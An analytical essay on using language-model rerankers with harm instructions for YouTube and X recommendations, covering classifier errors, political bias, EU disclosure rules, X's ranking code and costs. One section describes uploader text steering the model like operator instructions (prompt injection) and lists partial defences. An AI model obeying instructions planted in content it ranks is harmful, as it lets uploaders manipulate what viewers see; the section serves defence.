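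The 62 percent may also not apply to the recommendations in the main experiment. The published averages imply that GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged about 42 percent of the ordinary videos in the 300-video sample, but it flagged only about 21 percent of all videos recommended to right-leaning viewers. Its false-alarm rate must be much lower there, so the sample was probably harder to classify than the real lists. Problematic videos were also more common in the sample, at a little over 40 percent, and precision usually falls when such videos are rarer. The lower false-alarm rate would raise precision in the real lists, while the rarity of problematic videos would reduce it, and the study doesn't show which effect is larger.

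Labelling errors also limit how low the problematic AUC can go. Suppose 38 percent of flagged videos are actually ordinary, the classifier misses no problematic videos, and a perfect reranker puts only the truly problematic ones last. The wrongly flagged videos would then be scattered among the other ordinary videos and would rank above half of them on average. The AUC would be 0.38 × 0.5, or 0.19. GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.24 may therefore be closer to the best achievable result than it appears.

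### When the instruction and the test share their words

The constrained prompt instructs the reranker not to promote "conspiratorial" or "extremist" content, and the labelling prompt uses the same two words to define success. GPT-4o-mini was both the labeller and one of the rerankers, so the study can count its mistakes as successes. If it mistakes the journalist's debunking video from the earlier example for a conspiracy video, it will move the video down when reranking and mark it as problematic when labelling.

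The results for the other two rerankers answer part of this objection. If GPT-4o-mini had benefited from grading its own work, it should have shown the largest drop in problematic videos, but it showed the smallest. Sol and Qwen3.8, which did none of the labelling, demoted the flagged videos much further, and Qwen3.8 also comes from a different developer. The main result is therefore not only due to GPT-4o-mini being scored against its own labels.

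But Sol and Qwen3.8 received the same words, and different models may interpret them in similar ways. Claude and Llama had a kappa of 0.61 with each other, higher than either had with people. If language models share a tendency to treat angry or distrustful videos as conspiratorial, adding more rerankers won't reveal it. A better test would have people label the top five videos from a sample of the reranked lists without knowing which prompt produced each list. Recalculating the results with Claude's labels would at least show how much they depend on how readily GPT-4o-mini flags videos.

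The rise in problematic videos under the personalization prompt is less open to this objection, because that prompt contains neither word. But personalization ranked right-leaning videos higher for right-leaning viewers, so if the classifier wrongly flags ordinary conservative videos, some of the apparent rise is only a rise in conservative content.

### Whose videos move down

Most of the videos flagged in the YouTube study lean right, and those labelled extremist are concentrated at the far right. This may be partly because the sample has more than three times as many right-leaning sessions as left-leaning ones. Problematic political content on YouTube may also lean right in general, or the classifier may be more likely to flag right-leaning videos. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't report separate error rates for left-leaning and right-leaning videos.

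Even if the model's flags were equally precise for left- and right-leaning videos, most of the mistakes would fall on one side. If 80 of every 100 flagged videos leaned right and 38 percent of flags were wrong on both sides, about 30 right-leaning videos and 8 left-leaning ones would be demoted by mistake. To test for bias, an operator should instead compare how often the model flags ordinary videos from each side. To do this, people must label many videos the model did not flag.

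The risk extends beyond conservatives. Kovacs and colleagues warn that definitions of hate speech and misinformation are contested and may be biased against marginalized groups. If someone quotes racist abuse to describe it, a classifier can mistake them for its author. What counts as radical also depends on what the majority currently believes. In 1900, support for women's right to vote would have counted as radical in most countries. A rule against radical positions would therefore tend to demote minority views, including ones that later become widely accepted.

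Defenders of such instructions reply that leaving them out is a choice too. Ghasemian and colleagues call prompt design "a value-laden choice rather than a neutral default", and their results support this: recommendations still favoured the viewer's own side when the prompt never mentioned politics. Existing feeds aren't neutral either, since YouTube already demotes what it calls borderline content and a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often.

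This reply shows that an operator can't stay neutral by leaving the instruction out. It doesn't justify any particular instruction, and some are much easier to defend than others. An operator could tell the model to rank last any video that calls for or praises violence against people, or that presents a claim from a published list of refuted claims as true. The instruction could exempt videos that report on or criticize such material. This would protect the radical party and, if the model read enough of it, the documentary. People would still argue about the list, but they could point to a specific entry and ask the operator to change it. The drawback is that a narrow rule leaves more material untouched, such as a video that hints at a plot without stating it.

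### What disclosure would involve

People can contest an instruction only if they know that it exists, what it covers and whether it affected their video. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) addresses each of these to some extent. It requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must include the most important criteria, the reasons for their relative importance and any options users have to change them. A harm rule that moves videos as far as the constrained prompt did would seem to qualify as a main parameter. But the platform doesn't have to publish the prompt, so it could write "we rank harmful content lower" without explaining what the model treats as harmful.

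In the European Union, a platform that demotes a video because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms must give the uploader a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule the platform applied and any use of automation. Platforms must also send these statements to a public database. The duty doesn't cover demotion on other grounds. If a conspiracy video is legal and the terms allow it, a platform could argue that ranking it low is ordinary ranking and needs no explanation. But platforms must also describe in their terms any restrictions they place on users' content, including those applied by algorithms, which weakens that argument.

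A constrained prompt makes such a statement difficult to write, because the ranking alone doesn't show whether a video came 25th because it was irrelevant or because it was extreme. The same video may also rank fifth for another user. A separate harm label with a short justification, like the one-sentence reason the YouTube study's classifier gave, would give the platform an explanation to send to the uploader.

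Uploaders then have at least six months to complain to the platform. They can also go to an independent dispute body, although its decisions aren't binding. Qualified staff must supervise the platform's decision on a complaint, so it can't leave the decision to a model alone. The staff need a written definition to judge the complaint against. If they have only the word "extremist", two reviewers might well disagree as often as the research assistants did.

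Platforms that use automated moderation must also report indicators of the moderation's accuracy and possible error rate at least once a year. A single figure could hide the problems described above, so a useful report would give precision and recall separately and break down errors by political side and language. It would also name the model and its version, because the same instruction has different effects on different models.

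The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess the risks their recommender systems pose to free expression, elections and protection from discrimination. They must do this every year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, which can include changing the recommender. These duties can conflict, since a harm instruction added to protect an election may also restrict lawful political speech. The law gives outside researchers access to platform data, which adds scrutiny beyond the platforms' own risk assessments and formal audits (Verfassungsblog, 2023). With the instruction, the harm labels and a sample of rankings made with and without the instruction, researchers could measure whose videos the platform demotes and how often it is wrong.

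## What an instruction to the model cannot reach

Even if a platform published its instruction and its harm labels, much of the recommender would stay unexplained. Before a reranker receives a video, an earlier stage selects it and another model summarizes it in a paragraph. Later stages may change the order again. An instruction to the reranker does not directly control any of these steps.

### Thirty candidates, 25 of them problematic

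If 25 of a viewer's 30 candidate videos are problematic, a perfect reranker can only put the five ordinary ones first. The other 25 still follow, because the model has to return every candidate and can't fetch others. This list scores 0.57 on the exposure score of Ghasemian and colleagues. A random order would average 0.83, so the best possible ranking removes less than a third of the exposure.

If $m$ of the 30 videos are ordinary, the lowest exposure that any reranker can reach is

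$$\frac{0.9^{m} - 0.9^{30}}{1 - 0.9^{30}}$$

| Problematic videos among 30 | Average exposure in random order | Exposure with all of them last | Largest possible reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 80% |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 66% |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 52% |
| 25 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 31% |

An instruction can therefore do the least for the viewers who get the most problematic candidates, and in the YouTube data those viewers tend to already watch such videos. How much this matters depends on how many recommendations a viewer sees. Someone who sees only five gets none of the 25, while someone who looks at ten has an exposure of 0.37.

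The candidate set also limits how good the top of the list can be. If the clearest explanation of how counties audit ballots isn't among the 30 candidates, the model can't rank it first, however the instruction is worded.

To change that, the operator has to change how candidates are generated. One option is to retrieve more of them. If one candidate in six is ordinary at any depth in the ranking, finding 30 ordinary videos takes 180 candidates. Another option is to add a second source that ignores the watch history, such as recent videos from a range of news channels. Both require access to the catalogue, so neither is available to a browser extension like the one in the partisan hostility experiment on X, which can only rearrange what the platform sends it.

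### What the summaries leave out

The summaries in the YouTube experiment cover the first 2,000 tokens (words and word fragments) of each transcript, or about 10 to 12 minutes of speech. At that speaking rate, an average 31-minute video contains roughly 4,000 words, and the reranker gets at most 150 words about the first third of the video. The longest video runs for 25 hours, so its summary covers less than 1 percent of it.

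If a host reads the news for 20 minutes and then starts talking about a secret plot, the reranker and the classifier that labelled the videos both miss the plot, because they receive only the opening segment. The study would count this video as ordinary wherever it ranked, so its results can't show how often this happened. They measure how well the instruction works on harm that is spoken early in a video.

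The prompt also contains no images or sound. A transcript doesn't record a misleading chart or an extremist symbol on a flag, and it is the same whether someone reads out a manifesto to mock it or to endorse it.

Some videos have no usable transcript. Ghasemian and colleagues obtained captions for 61,633 videos, about 83 percent of the total. The other 12,517 had no English captions, or their captions had been removed or switched off. A system that depends on transcripts can judge such a video by its title at most, so the operator needs a separate rule for it. Ranking these videos last would penalize harmless channels in other languages, while leaving them in place would mean the instruction has no effect on them.

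X feeds more of each post to its labelling models. According to the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale, X's code includes a component that processes images and another that transcribes the audio of videos. But more input doesn't always improve the labels, since text alone gave better ones in the TikTok audit mentioned earlier.

For long videos, an operator could first try using five 400-token passages from different points in the transcript instead of one opening passage of 2,000 tokens, which keeps the amount of text the same. Short passages lack context, so the operator would have to compare the resulting labels with labels from people who had watched the whole video.

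### Text written by people who want to rank

Uploaders want their videos to rank well, and their titles and transcripts may misrepresent the content. The model may also follow this text as if it were part of the operator's instructions. In listwise ranking, all 30 summaries are in the same prompt, so one of them could also affect where the model ranks other people's videos.

An operator has several partial defences:

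- Put the rules in the system message and mark the item text clearly as material to judge.
- Have a separate model summarize the transcript. This removes the uploader's exact wording, although the summary still depends on what the uploader chose to say, and the title goes in unchanged.
- Judge harm one video at a time, so that the text of one video can't change the label of another.
- Let software limit how many places a single answer can lift a video above its position in the platform's order, and have people review videos that often hit the limit.

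In X's published code, as one blogger reads it in Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), fixed rules can overturn a language model's judgment. The model looks through a thread and flags replies that seem to be coordinated spam. The rules discard a flag if, for instance, it is the only one in the thread or the person who started the thread has already replied to the flagged reply's author. If a flag passes these checks, the program sets the reply's ranking score to zero and adds a label that can limit its visibility.

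### A ranking model with no place for an instruction

On X, the model that orders the feed doesn't take written instructions at all, even though X calls it "Grok-based" and Grok is best known as a chatbot. X (2026) describes the process in the May 2026 README of its public ranking code:

1. The system collects recent posts from accounts the person follows, and searches all other posts for ones that match the person's past engagement.
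2. It removes duplicates, old posts, blocked authors and posts with keywords the person has muted.
3. A model called Phoenix predicts how likely the person is to take each of 15 actions, such as liking, replying to or reporting the post.
4. A program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. It then lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts those of posts from accounts the person doesn't follow.
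5. The highest-scoring posts go through a final filter, which removes spam, violence, gore and similar material.

The score in the fourth step is

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of action $i$.

Phoenix has the architecture of a language model, but X trained it on engagement. Its README, *Phoenix*, lists the inputs as the user, the posts and their authors, the user's past actions, and the part of the app where those actions took place. The model receives users, posts and authors as hashes, which are numbers computed from their IDs, and uses them to look up what it has learned about each one. Code quoted in Mintlify's *Hash-based embeddings* matches this description. The listed inputs include neither the text of a post nor a prompt, so there is nowhere to write an instruction such as "do not promote conspiracy theories".

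The negative weights on blocking, muting and reporting offer some protection, because a post ranks lower if the model predicts that the person will react in one of these ways. But someone who enjoys conspiracy theories rarely reports them, so the people most drawn to such posts get the least protection.

Phoenix can't follow a request for diverse viewpoints either, because X designed it to score each post independently of the other candidates. This keeps scores consistent and lets the system store them. The later adjustment for repeated authors adds variety in authors, but ten different authors can all make the same claim.

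The operator of such a system can still instruct a model that labels posts. X has a separate service for this, called Grox, which detects spam, sorts posts into categories and enforces policies. The instruction's wording then affects only the label, and other code determines the label's effect.

Suppose a conspiratorial post has a 5 percent chance of a like and a 10 percent chance of a reply, while an ordinary post has chances of 8 and 2 percent. In documentation that accompanied Twitter's 2023 code, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. With a weight of 1 for likes, the conspiratorial post scores 0.05 + 27 × 0.10, or 2.75, and the ordinary one scores 0.62. If a harm label multiplies the score by 0.75, the conspiratorial post drops to 2.06 and still ranks far ahead. Even if the label is always correct, the order reverses only if the operator sets the factor below about 0.23.

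A label can also have no effect on the ranking. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found such a label in the version of the code that X released in September 2025. When the labelling layer is on, Grok labels each post's political inclination, such as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label is only for tracking metrics and doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score adjustment or model input that uses it.

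### What the published code leaves open

Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through roughly 615,000 lines of code. In 13 places, they reached something X had not released. The missing parts include the ranking models, the prompts behind Grok's labels and the definitions of those labels. Four filters can remove posts that Grok marks as gore, adult content, spam or violence. They are off by default, and the code doesn't show whether X turns them on. All 30 ranking weights have a default of zero, so the real values must come from elsewhere.

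The release also contained old code that the current feed never runs. Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 references to settings in that code, which would have looked like further gaps if they hadn't checked. Likewise, finding a harm rule in a repository doesn't prove that it affects anyone's feed.

Their audit doesn't cover the separate repository that X opened in January 2026, which fills some of the gaps. X expanded it in August, and Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said the release includes the central ranking code and the systems that filter problematic content. Some users who posted at least ten times in the past month can also download a file showing how the ranking system has treated their posts and account.

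X's release still leaves out a lot. The released copy of Phoenix is a small, frozen snapshot, while the version X runs is larger and continuously trained. X also withheld the spam classifier's prompts to make the system harder to game, according to a note in the code reported by Onyx Digital Intelligence. This concern is reasonable, and Bekavac and Mayer accept that publishing all moderation rules would help coordinated groups evade them. Without the prompts, though, outsiders can find where a label takes effect but can't learn how X tells the model to recognize spam.

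The 2026 design is also harder to interpret than a list of rules. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann points out that earlier versions directly revealed special treatment of Elon Musk's posts. In a trained model, a similar preference could be spread over millions of numbers. Researchers would have to test the production model to find it, which they can't do with the code alone.

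### Generative models elsewhere on the site

A platform may also use generative models to suggest searches or describe images, and an instruction to the reranker doesn't affect those models. If a viewer types the name of a conspiracy theory and the search box suggests more specific versions of it, the viewer can still reach videos that the reranker demoted in the sidebar.

In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, Herlihy, Xi and colleagues at Pinterest (2025) argue that existing lists of harms don't fully cover recommenders that use generative models. They warn that a system may guess a person's age, gender or ethnicity wrongly and then rely too heavily on the guess. They also cite earlier work in which a conversational recommender suggested cheaper restaurants when it encountered names associated with Black people, and a rule against extremist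 content addresses neither problem.

They also describe harms from well-meant safeguards. One is "sanitization", which can occur when a person's input doesn't fit the designer's aims or the model's built-in tendencies. For example, a model told to avoid extremism might steer a former member of an extremist group away from the accounts of others who left.

### What happens after the first list

The YouTube experiment scored single lists that no viewer saw. On a live site, the first reranked list would affect what the person watches next, and the new watch history would affect both the next candidates and which of them the reranker ranks as relevant.

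A simple invented model illustrates how much this could matter. Let $s$ be the share of problematic videos among the candidates and $v$ their share of what the person watches:

$$s_{t+1} = 0.05 + 0.75\,v_t \qquad\qquad v_t = c\,s_t + k$$

Here $c$ is the effect of the reranker, with 1 meaning no change, and $k$ is what the person finds through search. Without a reranker or searches, both shares settle at 0.20. A reranker with $c = 0.5$ cuts problematic viewing from recommendations to 0.10 on the first list. If the person doesn't search for more, each round brings fewer problematic candidates, and problematic viewing settles at 0.04. If the person makes up for the loss by searching ($k = 0.08$), it settles at about 0.17, close to the original 0.20. An experiment that scores only the first list would show the same halving in both cases.

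Real feedback works in more ways than this. Someone may scroll down and click on a demoted video, and a platform that corrects for position could treat a click in 25th place as a sign of unusually strong interest. Demotion can also reinforce itself, because a video that fewer people see gets fewer clicks, and a ranking model trained on those clicks may come to predict little engagement from anyone. X trains its model continuously, so this could happen quickly there.

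The DiscomfortFilter study and the test of demotion on automated YouTube accounts provide some evidence that the helpful kind of feedback exists. But the first had no comparison group, and the second couldn't show whether real users would get annoyed and go looking for what was missing.

Because of this feedback, the size of a penalty does not reliably predict its effect. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned against concluding that their reach rose by the same factor. The increase depended on the user and the post, and only an experiment could measure it. Likewise, halving a harmful post's score would not necessarily halve its reach.

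Creators who lose views may also change what they do. Some may make milder videos, which is roughly what the operator wants. Others may keep the message but change the presentation, or move their audience to another site. An instruction that worked well in its first month could therefore work less well in its sixth, even if the wording and the model stay the same.

In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026) simulated active opponents of this sort. LLM agents with different opinions posted messages to one another and updated their views, while some of them pushed toward the extremes. Even a few of these manipulators raised polarization considerably. Countermeasures, including changes to which posts agents received, reduced the effect but generally didn't return polarization to its original level. The simulation included no recommender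 and no people, so we can't use it to predict what YouTube creators would do. It does illustrate that a defence can help without fully cancelling an opponent's efforts.

To find out what a harm instruction does over time, an operator would have to assign it to some viewers at random for several months and count everything they watch, including what they find through search.

### The cost of each refresh

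Each reranked list requires up to 40 summaries, ten for the watch history and 30 for the candidates. At 150 words each, that is up to 6,000 words, or roughly 8,000 tokens, not counting the titles and instructions. Turning the personalization prompt into the constrained one takes five more sentences, which add about 90 words, or 1.5 percent. An operator who already uses an LLM to rerank therefore pays almost nothing extra for the harm instruction, but one who adds an LLM just to use that instruction must also pay to process the rest of the prompt.

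Running one prompt on one model for all 9,848 lists in the YouTube experiment takes up to 59 million words of input. A site with a million refreshes a day would process that many words in about 14 minutes. At an assumed price of $0.50 per million input tokens, the site would pay about $4,000 a day for input alone, and a site with 100 million refreshes a day would pay about $400,000. The summaries cost less because the site writes each one once and can reuse it for every viewer.

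Fixing the other limits makes this worse. With 180 candidates, the prompt grows to up to 28,500 words, almost five times its original length. X's 2025 code gathered about 1,700 posts for each timeline, and 1,700 video summaries would take up to 255,000 words. Longer summaries would cover more of each video but lengthen the prompt in proportion.

Waiting time is also a constraint, because the model has to write out all 30 entries before the program has a complete order. A video site can do this while the current video plays, but a feed has to be ready when the person opens the app.

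An operator who only wants to demote harmful videos could store a harm label for each video and call the reranker only when a list contains a flagged one. If three lists in ten did, the operator would make 70 percent fewer calls. Most of the avoided calls would be for viewers who rarely get such videos, while nearly every list for someone with a history full of stolen-election videos would still need one.
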